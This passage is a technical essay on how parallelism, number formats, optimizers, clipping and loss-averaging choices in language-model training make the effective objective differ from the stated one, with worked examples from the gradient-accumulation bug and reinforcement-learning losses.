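# How parallelism and hardware configuration change the objective a model is trained on

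## What a training objective is and how the work is divided among machines

A training objective is the function that a developer wants training to minimise or maximise. For a language model, it is usually the model's average error in predicting each next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. Training minimises this function indirectly, through a long series of small changes to the model's parameters, often more than a hundred thousand. A program running on many processors calculates each change from a sample of the text, using arithmetic of limited precision, so the formula alone does not determine what the model learns. Engineers split the work among processors to save time and memory. Most ways of splitting it leave the objective unchanged, but some change it without stopping the run or producing an error message.

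### Loss, gradient and optimizer step

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The usual loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows as that probability falls. Over $N$ tokens the mean loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \ell_i(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

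The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Many machines can share the work because the gradient of a mean is the mean of the gradients. Each machine computes gradients for its own examples, and averaging the results gives the gradient for all the examples.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on clusters of GPUs, divides a training step into three parts. The forward pass computes the model's outputs, the backward pass computes the gradient, and the optimizer step changes the parameters. The global batch is all the examples that contribute to one optimizer step. Hugging Face gives its size as 4 to 60 million tokens for recent language models.

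The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It computes the gradient $g$ of the mean loss on one global batch and moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance in the opposite direction, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Any single $g$ is noisy, but if every token is equally likely to enter a batch and counts equally once there, the average of $g$ over all possible batches is exactly $\nabla L$.

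Most developers use Adam instead, which keeps two running averages for each parameter:

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $m$ tracks recent gradients and $v$ tracks their squares, the hats mark a correction for both starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ makes parameters move at similar speeds whether their gradients are large or small. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the optimizers used to train prominent language models. Every optimizer on the list that a developer has disclosed is a variant of Adam, AdamW (Adam with a separate term that shrinks the weights) or the newer Muon. The runs that use Muon still train some of their parameters with AdamW.

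### One model on four GPUs

An example run trains a model with eight layers and one billion parameters on four GPUs, using a global batch of 32 sequences of equal length. A distributed run normally starts one process per GPU, and each process is called a rank.

Under data parallelism, each rank holds a full copy of the model, processes 8 of the 32 sequences, and computes the mean gradient over those 8. The four ranks then average their results and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Because the sequences have equal length, the average of the four means is the mean over all 32. If the lengths were unequal, some tokens would count for more than others.

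Now suppose a GPU has memory for only 2 sequences at a time. The rank then runs four forward and backward passes, each on a micro-batch of 2, adds up the gradients, and takes an optimizer step only after the fourth. This is called gradient accumulation, and it gives a total batch of 2 sequences × 4 passes × 4 ranks = 32 sequences. The developer has to divide the summed gradients by the right number. Hugging Face recommends averaging them so that the result does not depend on the number of passes.

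In 32-bit numbers, this model takes 4 GB for parameters, 4 GB for gradients and 8 GB for the optimizer state (Adam's two running averages). Plain data parallelism stores all 16 GB on each of the four GPUs. A family of methods called ZeRO removes this repetition by having each rank keep a slice and fetch the rest when a layer needs it. By the formulas in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), memory per GPU falls to 10 GB if the ranks shard only the optimizer state, 7 GB if they also shard the gradients, and 4 GB if they shard the parameters too.

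Pipeline parallelism places consecutive groups of layers on different GPUs. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, an account of how engineers trained a 176-billion-parameter model in 2022, describes a four-GPU layout that combines pipeline and data parallelism. In the eight-layer model, GPU 0 would hold the first four layers and pass its results to GPU 2, which would hold the last four. GPUs 1 and 3 would hold a second copy in the same way. Each copy processes 16 of the 32 sequences in eight micro-batches of 2, which follow one another through the pipeline. The sequences are the same as before, but the code adds up their gradients in different groups.

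Tensor parallelism cuts through the layers themselves. A typical block multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a function (here GeLU) to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix $B$. If two GPUs split $A$ by columns and $B$ by rows, then

$$\mathrm{GeLU}(XA)\,B=\mathrm{GeLU}(XA_1)\,B_1+\mathrm{GeLU}(XA_2)\,B_2,$$

and each GPU can compute one term on its own. Neither has the answer until they add the two terms. The backward pass needs a matching addition, and Hugging Face counts two such exchanges per layer in each direction. If the code leaves one out, or performs it twice, the matrices still have the right shapes and training goes on.

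Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the standard form. The router computes probabilities $p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_r x)$ for a token $x$, and the layer returns $\sum_i p_i(x)E_i(x)$, summing only over the experts $E_i$ with the highest probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With one expert on each of four GPUs, each token travels to the GPU that holds its expert, and the result travels back. Each expert receives tokens from all four GPUs, so its gradient already contains contributions from the whole batch. An attention layer's gradient covers only the sequences on its own GPU until the GPUs average it, so the code has to treat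 the two kinds of parameter differently.

Large runs combine several of these methods. NVIDIA's software, for example, combines expert, tensor, pipeline, sequence and data parallelism (sequence parallelism splits long texts into segments). In exact arithmetic, every such layout regroups one large sum without changing its value, provided that the loss is a sum over examples and that the code performs each exchange once, with the right divisor. On a computer, the grouping can change the value even when both conditions hold.

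### Number formats and the order of a sum

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits. Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023), in *Unit Scaling*, write its value as

$$(-1)^{\text{sign}}\times 2^{\,e}\times\left(1+\frac{k}{2^{M}}\right),$$

where the exponent bits encode $e$ and the $M$ mantissa bits encode the whole number $k$. More exponent bits give a wider range. More mantissa bits give a finer grid. The 8-bit format, fp8, comes in two layouts that Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, proposed: E4M3 for weights and the values that pass between layers, and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range.

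| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest finite value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| fp8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| fp8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |

The product 256 × 256 is too large for fp16 to represent. bf16 can represent it, but has no number between 1 and 1.0078. Developers therefore mix precisions, running most of the forward and backward passes in bf16 and keeping a master copy of the weights in fp32, because a bf16 copy would lose many small updates. Two implementations of the same format can also give different results. Vasilev (2026) points out in *Golden Ruler* that one implementation of E4M3 converts 1,000 to 448 and another converts it to "not a number", and that the specification allows both.

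After each addition the machine rounds to the nearest number on the grid, so grouping matters. Writing $\oplus$ for addition in bf16,

$$(256\oplus 1)\oplus 1=256,\qquad 256\oplus(1\oplus 1)=258.$$

Between 256 and 512, consecutive bf16 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives an exact sum of 257, halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to the one whose last bit is zero, which is 256. Adding a second 1 gives 256 again. If the machine adds the two ones first, the result is 258. The same thing happens in fp32 at 16,777,216.

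Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*, a report on a training run that outsiders can recompute step by step, that a GPU splits a long sum across thousands of lanes and combines the partial sums in a pattern that depends on the hardware, while a conventional processor adds from one end to the other. The number of ranks also affects the result, because the ranks add their gradients together. Two mathematically equivalent layouts will therefore usually produce gradients that differ in the last bits. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) notes that deep-learning pipelines are sometimes extremely sensitive to such differences. This sensitivity affects how far two runs drift apart, but it does not establish whether they were minimising the same objective.

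### Stated and effective objectives

The stated objective is the loss or reward that a developer writes down or describes. The effective objective is the function, if one exists, whose gradient matches the average update that the code applies.

A test for whether the two agree goes as follows. Hold the parameters $\theta$ fixed. Let $u$ be the gradient that the code passes to the optimizer; it depends on the batch $B$ and on other random choices $r$, such as which text a model samples in reinforcement learning. Average over both,

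$$U(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{B,r}\big[u(\theta;B,r)\big],$$

and compare $U(\theta)$ with $\nabla L(\theta)$, the gradient of the stated loss. If $U$ equals $\nabla L$ times a positive constant, the objective has not changed and the developer has in effect picked another learning rate. Otherwise a mismatch has to come from somewhere, and it can take two forms.

The average update may be the gradient of a different loss. With unequal token weights, for example, the code minimises $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$ with weights $w_i$ that nobody chose. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives a starker example from reinforcement learning, where training raises the probability of actions that bring reward. Developers usually say they maximise a discounted total, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ times its value, but much of the code leaves one of the discount factors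 out of the gradient formula. In one small problem with a single parameter and $\gamma=0$, the stated objective is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability of a certain action, and the average update is exactly the negative of that objective's gradient. The code therefore maximises $1-2p$, and exact updates drive the agent toward the lowest possible return. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight papers behind the algorithms in a popular software library and found that only one acknowledged the omission.

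The average update may also be the gradient of no function at all, in which case there is no effective objective to name.

When $U$ does equal $\nabla L$, differences between two runs affect only the path of training. Batch order is one example. Donaghy and colleagues note that in conventional data loaders, changing the number of data-parallel workers changes that order but not the average over batches. Loss scaling is another example. Developers multiply the loss by a constant to keep small gradients within the range of fp16, then divide the gradients by the same constant before the optimizer step. Such runs can still produce different models, just as runs with different random seeds can, because a neural network's loss has many low points and a small early difference can lead to a different one.

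### Updates that are the gradient of nothing

A set of arrows, one at each point, need not be the slope of any loss. If the loss is height above a map, anyone who walks a closed loop ends at the height where they began, so the climbs and descents cancel. The arrows $(-y,x)$ at each point $(x,y)$ run anticlockwise around the origin. If they pointed uphill, a walker who followed them in a circle would climb the whole way and still return to the starting height, which is impossible.

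Calculus has a local version of the same check. If $F=(F_1,F_2)$ is the gradient of a smooth function, then $\partial F_1/\partial\theta_2$ and $\partial F_2/\partial\theta_1$ must be equal, because both are the same second derivative of that function. Nota and Thomas apply the check to an agent with two parameters that makes two choices in a row. With $\sigma$ for the S-shaped function that turns a parameter into a probability, the update without the missing discount factor is

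$$F_1=\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\qquad F_2=\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

Unless $\gamma=1$, the two cross-derivatives differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive everywhere, so this update is not the gradient of any objective, even locally. When $\gamma=1$, the cross-derivatives are equal and $F$ is the gradient of $\sigma(\theta_1)\sigma(\theta_2)$.

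Dividing the work among machines can also leave a run without an effective objective in the strict sense. Suppose that two ranks each hold half of a layer's weights and a mistake doubles the gradient on the second rank only. The update is then $(\partial_1 L,\,2\,\partial_2 L)$. Its cross-derivatives are $\partial_{12}L$ and $2\,\partial_{12}L$, which differ wherever the two halves interact, so the update is not the gradient of any function. Under plain SGD the effect is mild, because a small enough average step still lowers $L$ and the update is zero at exactly the points where $\nabla L$ is zero.

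So when updates do not follow a gradient, we should ask where they lead. Nota and Thomas give a reassuring example in temporal-difference learning, a standard method for predicting future reward. It does not in general follow a gradient, yet it converges to a useful answer for linear models under the usual conditions. With nonlinear models it can diverge.

### Why Adam and gradient clipping make the test approximate

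The test applies to the gradient passed to the optimizer. That is enough for SGD, which moves the parameters by a fixed multiple of the gradient, but not for Adam. Adam divides by a quantity that also depends on the gradient noise, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages, so two setups with the same average gradient can have different average updates.

The problem is easy to see in the extreme case where Adam has no memory ($\beta_1=\beta_2=0$) and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, so that each update uses only the sign of the gradient. If one batch in ten produces a gradient of +9 at the minimum of some loss and the other nine produce −1, the mean gradient is zero, and so is SGD's average update. But the signs average to −0.8, so Adam moves away from the minimum.

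With realistic settings the effect is weaker but does not vanish. In *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, Dereich and Jentzen (2024) define an "Adam vector field" that describes Adam's large-scale motion and show that it differs from the negative gradient. They prove that Adam settles where this field is zero, which is typically not where the gradient is zero. Dereich and colleagues then fully solved a simple case, a squared-error loss on data that take two values. They found that, as the learning rate decays, Adam reaches the minimum at every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric, while SGD reaches it whether or not they are.

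This effect probably matters little in practice when batches are large. The extra error in Dereich and colleagues' bound shrinks in proportion to $(1-\beta_2)/M$, where $M$ is the number of examples in the batch. For $M=32$ and $\beta_2=0.95$ they get 1/640, and they estimate that ordinary noise hides the extra error until the learning rate falls to about 1/409,600. Language-model batches are far larger than 32 sequences. However, the bound holds for bowl-shaped losses, and neural networks' losses don't have that shape. The comparison with noise also ignores constants.

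The gap comes from noise in the gradients. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) shows that Adam converges to a zero of the gradient on problems without randomness. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) shows exact convergence under a condition that is plausible when a model can fit every data point, and otherwise only convergence to a neighbourhood of such a zero. Language models in pretraining are not close to fitting every data point. For example, the 2-billion-parameter model that Foreman reports on finished training on 7.77 trillion tokens with a loss of 2.03.

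Gradient clipping is the other complication. To keep occasional huge gradients from disrupting training, developers set a threshold and scale down any gradient whose length exceeds it. *U-Clip* (2023) gives an example of how this can change the objective. On each step the algorithm receives, with equal chance, the gradient of $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$ or of $\tfrac12(x+3)^2$, so the average loss has its only minimum at $x=0$. If the gradients are clipped to the range from −1 to 1, then anywhere between −2 and 2 the clipped gradient is −1 or +1 with equal chance. Its average is zero, so the effective objective is flat across that whole interval.

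*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) calls this bias unavoidable when gradients are noisy, and shows that it can affect the step's direction as well as its length. However, *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) proves that the average clipped step still points downhill if the noise never exceeds a fixed bound and the threshold is large enough relative to the noise.

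Gradient clipping can also make the update depend on how the work is divided among machines. Suppose two ranks hold gradients of +5 and −1, and the clipping threshold is 1. If the code averages the gradients first, it gets 2 and clips it to 1. If each rank clips its own gradient first, the results are +1 and −1, which average to zero. The examples, the loss and the threshold are the same in both cases.

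The test needs a second check when the optimizer is Adam or the code clips gradients. Comparing $U$ with $\nabla L$ before those operations still detects wrong weights, missing sums and wrong divisors. To conclude that two layouts train on the same objective, we must also check that they clip at the same point and give the optimizer gradients with the same spread around the average. Splitting a fixed global batch among more ranks passes this check, up to rounding, when the loss is a plain mean over tokens and the code divides by the total number of tokens. A layout that keeps the same average but makes the gradients noisier fails, because Adam and clipping can turn the added noise into a shift in the average step.

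## How splitting a batch changes the weight of each token

When the loss is a mean over tokens, splitting the batch leaves the objective unchanged only if the code divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. For years, popular training software instead took the mean on each micro-batch and then averaged those means. If the micro-batches hold different numbers of tokens, this gives more weight to each token in the smaller ones.

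### Local means and the global mean

Suppose the code splits a global batch into $M$ micro-batches, which may run one after another on a single rank or side by side on several. Micro-batch $m$ has $n_m$ supervised tokens, meaning tokens that count toward the loss. Padding tokens, which bring short sequences up to a common length, don't count, and in fine-tuning the user's prompt usually doesn't either. Let $S_m$ be the sum of the losses over the supervised tokens in micro-batch $m$, and let $N=\sum_m n_m$. The two averages are

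$$L_{\text{local}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{S_m}{n_m},\qquad L_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}S_m.$$

When a batch of $N$ tokens is split into $M$ micro-batches, the weight of each token depends on how the loss is averaged. If we average the loss within each micro-batch and then average those results, a token in micro-batch $m$, which has $n_m$ tokens, has weight $1/(Mn_m)$. If we average over the whole batch at once, every token has weight $1/N$. The first weight is $\bar n/n_m$ times the second, where $\bar n=N/M$ is the average number of tokens per micro-batch, so a token counts double if its micro-batch is half the average size. The two weights are the same in pretraining on text cut into pieces of a fixed length, because the micro-batches have equal token counts, but they usually differ in fine-tuning on conversations.

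*SpecOPD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for training a small model to guess a larger model's next tokens, gives a worked example. One rank has a single scored token with a loss of 0.1, and another has nine scored tokens whose losses add up to 2.7. Averaging within each rank gives 0.1 and 0.3, and the mean of those two averages is 0.2. Averaging over all ten tokens instead gives 2.8/10, or 0.28. When the rank averages are combined, the single token has weight 1/2 and each of the others has weight 1/18, so it counts nine times as much as any of them.

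Regrouping the same ten tokens changes the answer again. Suppose sequence A contains the lone token, and sequences B, C and D each contain three of the other nine, with a total loss of 0.9 per sequence.

| Micro-batches | Loss | Weight of A's token | Weight of each token in B | Weight of each token in C or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D together | 0.28 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| A; then B, C and D | 0.20 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
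| A and B; then C and D | 0.275 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| A; B; C; D | 0.25 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Shuffling doesn't average these differences away over a long run, because a token in a long sequence always sits in a micro-batch that is at least that long. Suppose half the sequences in a data set have 100 tokens and half have 1,000, and the micro-batches are filled at random. With one sequence per micro-batch, a token from a short sequence has on average 10 times the weight of a token from a long one. With two sequences the ratio is about 4.2, and with eight it is about 1.3. The average update is the gradient of a weighted loss, and the weights depend on the micro-batch size, which engineers usually choose to fit the GPU's memory.

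The fix is to count the tokens across all ranks first. Data-parallel software normally averages gradients over the $R$ ranks, so in Liu and colleagues' corrected version each rank computes the gradient of $R\,S_r/N$ instead of its own mean loss, where $S_r$ is the rank's summed loss and $N$ is the total token count. In their example, the two ranks contribute 0.02 and 0.54, which average to 0.28. Together AI's *gradient accumulation* documentation describes a current trainer that gets the same result by scaling each micro-batch's mean loss by its share of the global token count, then summing the gradients across ranks without averaging.

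Liu and colleagues pool the counts across ranks, but only within each accumulation step. They weight the steps equally and note that pooling across all steps would generally give a different loss. In one of their recipes, six ranks process 48 sequences in eight steps of six, so a token's weight still depends on the other five sequences in its step. Running that recipe on twelve ranks with four steps would keep the global batch the same but slightly change the objective.

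### How the fault spread and how developers fixed it

Averaging the mean losses of micro-batches is reasonable when each example has one label, as in image classification, but wrong for texts of different lengths. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user asked why the code averaged over accumulation steps when the method is supposed to add gradients. The reply was that the loss is usually a mean over the samples in a batch, so averaging is its natural extension. A PyTorch user worked out the difference for texts in *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*. For two sequences with 7 and 10 tokens, the full batch divides the summed loss by 17, but accumulation divides one loss by 7 and the other by 10.

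In *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software, credits the first report of the fault, in 2021, to someone identified only as Zhaofeng, and a rediscovery in October 2024 to Benjamin Marie. Unsloth reproduced the fault by holding the batch at 16 sequences while varying the micro-batch size from 1 to 16. Runs with more accumulation steps had higher training loss. Other researchers had already found the same gap when they accumulated in 32-bit numbers, which counts against the popular explanation of rounding error. When Unsloth removed the divisor and trained on the sum of the token losses, the loss curves coincided. This is good evidence that the divisor was the cause.

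The loss curves alone are a poor measure of how much the models differed, because two layouts report different losses even for identical weights. Unsloth also compared the trained weights. It used LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to the model and trains only those, and measured each result's distance from the full-batch result. The distance rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps increased. Unsloth attributes 0.0068 of the distance to rounding. It also states that its fix shrinks the distance more than tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with that rounding figure unless the two come from different settings. These distances can't be converted to percentages without the overall size of the LoRA weights.

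Unsloth offers a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, but the proof assumes that every sequence has the same summed loss. Under that assumption short sequences must have a higher loss per token, and the fault gives those tokens extra weight. Liu and colleagues' example goes the other way, with 0.2 against 0.28. Writing $a_m=S_m/n_m$ for the local means, the general relation is

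$$L_{\text{local}}-L_{\text{global}}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_m,a_m)}{\bar n},$$

where the covariance runs over the micro-batches. In the example it is 0.4 and $\bar n$ is 5, which gives the gap of −0.08. The faulty loss is higher whenever smaller micro-batches have the higher loss per token. That is plausible for ordinary text, since the opening words of a passage have little context to predict them from. The same formula holds with gradients in place of losses. Two layouts can therefore report equal losses and still push the parameters in different directions.

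A trainer that divides each micro-batch's loss by the total token count needs that count before the first backward pass, but the old code loaded one micro-batch at a time. On 16 October 2024, muellerzr (2024) proposed a change to Transformers, Hugging Face's library of language models, that loads all the micro-batches for a step in advance, counts their tokens and passes the total to the loss function. Unsloth announced the next day that it had worked with Hugging Face on the fix.

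That change dealt with accumulation steps. In *Add DDP token averaging for equivalent non-parallel training similar to #34191*, sbwww then pointed out that data-parallel training seemed to have the same error across ranks, and proposed a single token count over GPUs, accumulation steps and micro-batches. With only the first fix, a trainer weights tokens correctly on one GPU but not on eight.

Other mistakes affected the scale of the loss. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of release 4.46.1 reported that the trainer multiplied the loss by the number of accumulation steps, and that the problem went away in the development version. A constant factor acts as a different learning rate under SGD, and Adam nearly cancels it, so it does far less harm than uneven weights. A 2026 change, *Fix num_items_in_batch over-counting for causal LM losses*, corrected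 a smaller error, in which the divisor included the first token of each sequence. That token should not be counted because there is no earlier token to predict it from. On sequences of 100 tokens, counting it makes the divisor about 1% too large.

The trainer still uses the old rule as a fallback. According to Hugging Face, it divides by the number of prediction targets if a custom loss function accepts that number as an argument, and otherwise by the number of accumulation steps. A custom loss function that takes its own mean and doesn't accept that argument therefore produces the old weighting.

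### Equal weight for examples or for tokens

In the Hacker News thread on *Bugs in LLM Training*, a commenter called xcodevn defended the old behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", because it gives every example equal weight while the fix gives every token equal weight. Another commenter, oergiR, replied that this isn't really a choice, because training with the fix maximises the probability of the data.

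oergiR is right if the aim is to model the text as it occurs. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token enters with the same weight. But a developer who fine-tunes an assistant may want something else. In a set of 90 answers of 10 tokens and 10 essays of 1,000, equal weight per token gives the essays 92% of the total weight, and equal weight per example gives them 10%. The blog post *loss reduction* describes the trade-off in the same terms: averaging within each sample plays down the tokens of long responses, while pooling the tokens lets long responses swamp short ones. Either can be a sensible objective, and the choice matters for a mix of short refusals and long answers, for instance.

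However, local averaging delivers equal weight per example only when each micro-batch holds exactly one example. In the table above, only the last row does so. Grouping A with B gives A an eighth of the total weight and B three eighths, and putting A on its own gives it half. No one would choose those weights on purpose. A developer who wants equal weight per example can compute each example's mean and divide their sum by the number of examples in the global batch,

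$$L_{\text{example}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{S_i}{n_i},$$

which gives the same answer however the code groups the examples. So I would count xcodevn's point as an argument for writing that formula into the code, and a weak defence of software that reaches it only at one micro-batch size.

### When the weighting changes from step to step

Dividing by the global token count makes a step independent of how the code splits the batch. Each token still has a weight of $1/N_B$, where $N_B$ is the number of tokens in its global batch. If some batches hold short sequences and others hold long ones, tokens in the batches of short sequences get more weight over the whole run.

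Song, Shi and colleagues measured this effect in September 2026 in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*. They wanted to know why training on short recordings first, as speech researchers sometimes do, seems to help. They trained an 87-million-parameter model on speech tokenized by a program called Mimi, with 64 chunks per batch. One set of runs shuffled the chunks in every epoch (a pass through the data). Another grouped chunks of similar length into the same batch during the first epoch, ran those batches in random order, and shuffled normally afterwards. Each set had eight runs, paired by random seed.

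Under the usual batch mean, grouping lowered perplexity from 31.857 to 31.682, an improvement of 0.175. (Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per token, and lower is better.) Presenting the same grouped batches from short to long removed 0.120 of that improvement, so the benefit did not come from seeing short recordings first. However, grouping made the batches' token counts very uneven. Their spread, as a fraction of the average, rose from 0.038 to 0.309, and tokens in the shortest quarter of chunks each received about 2.87 times as much weight as tokens in the longest quarter.

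Song and colleagues then replaced the batch's own token count with a single divisor for every batch in both sets of runs. The shuffled runs barely changed, from 31.857 to 31.856, while the grouped runs got worse, from 31.682 to 31.880. The effect of grouping therefore went from −0.175 to +0.024, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it shifted upward in all eight pairs. Grouping also made no significant difference with two other speech tokenizers, whose chunks varied much less in length, which fits the same explanation.

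Perplexity originally improved by only about half a percent, on a small model, and early stopping let some of the shuffled runs finish after fewer updates than the grouped ones. But the experiment shows how the effect of a changed divisor can be mistaken for an effect of the data. A researcher who compared only the first two sets of runs would have concluded that grouping by length helps the model learn.

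### Token, sequence and rollout means in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text by making several attempts at a task, called rollouts. GRPO, a widely used method, raises or lowers the probability of a rollout's tokens according to the rollout's advantage, which compares its reward with the average reward of other rollouts for the same prompt. The developer has to decide how to average over tokens.

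The GRPO loss averages within each sequence and then across sequences, so each token in a sequence of length $L$ has a weight proportional to $1/L$. If two failed answers have the same negative advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the weight. The loss therefore penalizes long failures less per token than short ones, and reinforces short successes more per token than long ones. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens instead, which weights all tokens equally but lets long rollouts dominate the batch.

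When an agent uses tools, the software may cut one rollout into several training samples. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for training such agents, describes some of the causes. An agent may summarise its earlier work or hand part of the task to a second agent. A trivial difference in tokenization can also cause a split. The model might write "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", and the software might later read the same word back as "hav" and "ing". The recorded tokens no longer match, so the trainer starts a new sample. In the paper's coding runs, only 36% of rollouts remained a single sample, and the average rollout became 2.41 samples.

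He and colleagues compare three losses on a batch of three rollouts. Rollout A has two samples with 50 and 100 tokens, B has three samples with 30 tokens each, and C has one sample with 40. The rollout mean, which the framework slime uses, averages over all the tokens in each rollout and then over rollouts. Their formulas give each rollout the following share of the total weight:

| Loss | Rollout A | Rollout B | Rollout C |
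|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Sequence mean | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Rollout mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Under the sequence mean, B gets half the total weight because the software cut it into three. If the software had kept it whole, B would have had the same share as C. He and colleagues reject the sequence mean because they argue that the way the software happens to split the data should not affect the gradient. They consider the token mean and the rollout mean both sound in theory, but prefer the rollout mean because they found that the token mean can make training unstable when a batch contains many long failures.

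Splitting a rollout into several samples can also distort the advantage. Suppose one rollout gets a reward of 1 and is split into three samples, while another gets 0 and stays whole. Averaging over rollouts gives a baseline of 1/2, so the failed rollout's advantage is −1/2 before any rescaling. Averaging over samples raises the baseline to 3/4 and changes that advantage to −3/4, so it now depends on how the software split the successful rollout.

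He and colleagues tested these choices by training a 9-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 programming tasks. With sample-level advantages and the token mean, the best validation reward was 35.0%. Moving the advantage to the rollout level lowered it to 33.1%, and then switching to the rollout mean raised it to 38.2%. Only this last change isolates the effect of how the loss is averaged. The gain is sizeable, but they report no spread over seeds and held out only about 400 tasks. If they scored each model on all of those, sampling error alone is around 2.4 percentage points per score. They also did not test the sequence mean, so the case against it rests on the argument about accidental cuts.

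Each of these losses must also stay the same when the batch is split among ranks. A token mean requires the token count from every rank, as in pretraining, and a rollout mean requires the full length of each rollout, even if its samples are on different GPUs. He and colleagues therefore label each sample with its rollout before distributing the samples, and recommend keeping all the samples from one rollout in the same optimizer step.

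*FORKGRPO* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averages over yet another unit, the prompt. Its method starts new attempts from points partway through an earlier one, and the main part of its loss divides by the number of newly generated tokens for each prompt. Each worker handles one prompt at a time, so averaging over workers gives every prompt equal weight. This local averaging is deliberate and is written into the loss formula. The result is close to a global token mean, because each prompt produces between 5,912 and 6,656 new tokens and the weights can differ by at most 13%.

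### Clipping before or after the sum

Gradient clipping can reweight tokens even when every divisor is right. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MetaOPD*, a method for training a small model under a larger one's supervision, set out the usual rule. The code first combines the gradients from all micro-batches and ranks into one gradient $g$. It then computes a single length over all the parameters and multiplies $g$ by

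$$\kappa=\min\!\left(1,\frac{G}{\lVert g\rVert+\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $G$ is the threshold and $\varepsilon$ has the same role as in Adam. Every token's contribution shrinks by the same factor, so the direction of the gradient does not change. Together AI's trainer follows the same order.

Clipping on each rank before the exchange can cancel an update, as in the earlier example with gradients of +5 and −1. With more than one parameter, it can also change the update's direction, because the result is $\frac1R\sum_r\kappa_r g_r$, where $\kappa_r$ is the clipping factor for rank $r$'s gradient $g_r$. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two ranks hold the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging first gives (5, 0.5), which clips to about (0.995, 0.100) and points almost entirely along the first parameter. Clipping first shrinks the larger gradient to (1, 0), which removes nine tenths of the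 influence of that rank's examples, and leaves the other at (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the two parameters move equally.

This effect grows as the code splits the batch more finely. A gradient from a few examples is noisier than one from many, so its norm is larger on average and exceeds the threshold more often. A threshold that rarely clips the combined gradient can therefore clip the local gradient on every rank at nearly every step. If the code also averages local means, a token in micro-batch $m$ has weight $\kappa_m/(Mn_m)$. Dividing by $n_m$ gives tokens in small micro-batches more weight, but clipping may remove some of that increase, and the balance shifts as the model trains. Wang and colleagues do not compare the two orders, so it remains unclear how much this matters in a real run.

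Clipping also makes an otherwise harmless constant factor matter. Jia and colleagues sum the gradients from eight accumulation steps without dividing by eight, then clip the sum at a norm of 1.0. Adam alone would nearly cancel the factor of eight, but clipping now begins when the mean gradient has a norm above 1/8. Repeating the run on half as many GPUs, with 16 accumulation steps and the same threshold, would lower that cutoff to 1/16.

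## Losses that depend on which examples share a device

Dividing by the global token count works only when every token has its own loss. With some objectives, the loss on one example depends on the others processed with it, so the formula is incomplete until the developer specifies which examples to group together. If the software groups the examples on each GPU, the micro-batch size and the number of GPUs become part of the objective.

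A simple case is a loss that multiplies two batch averages, $a$ and $b$. For $M$ micro-batches of equal size,

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}a_jb_j=\bar a\,\bar b+\operatorname{Cov}(a_j,b_j).$$

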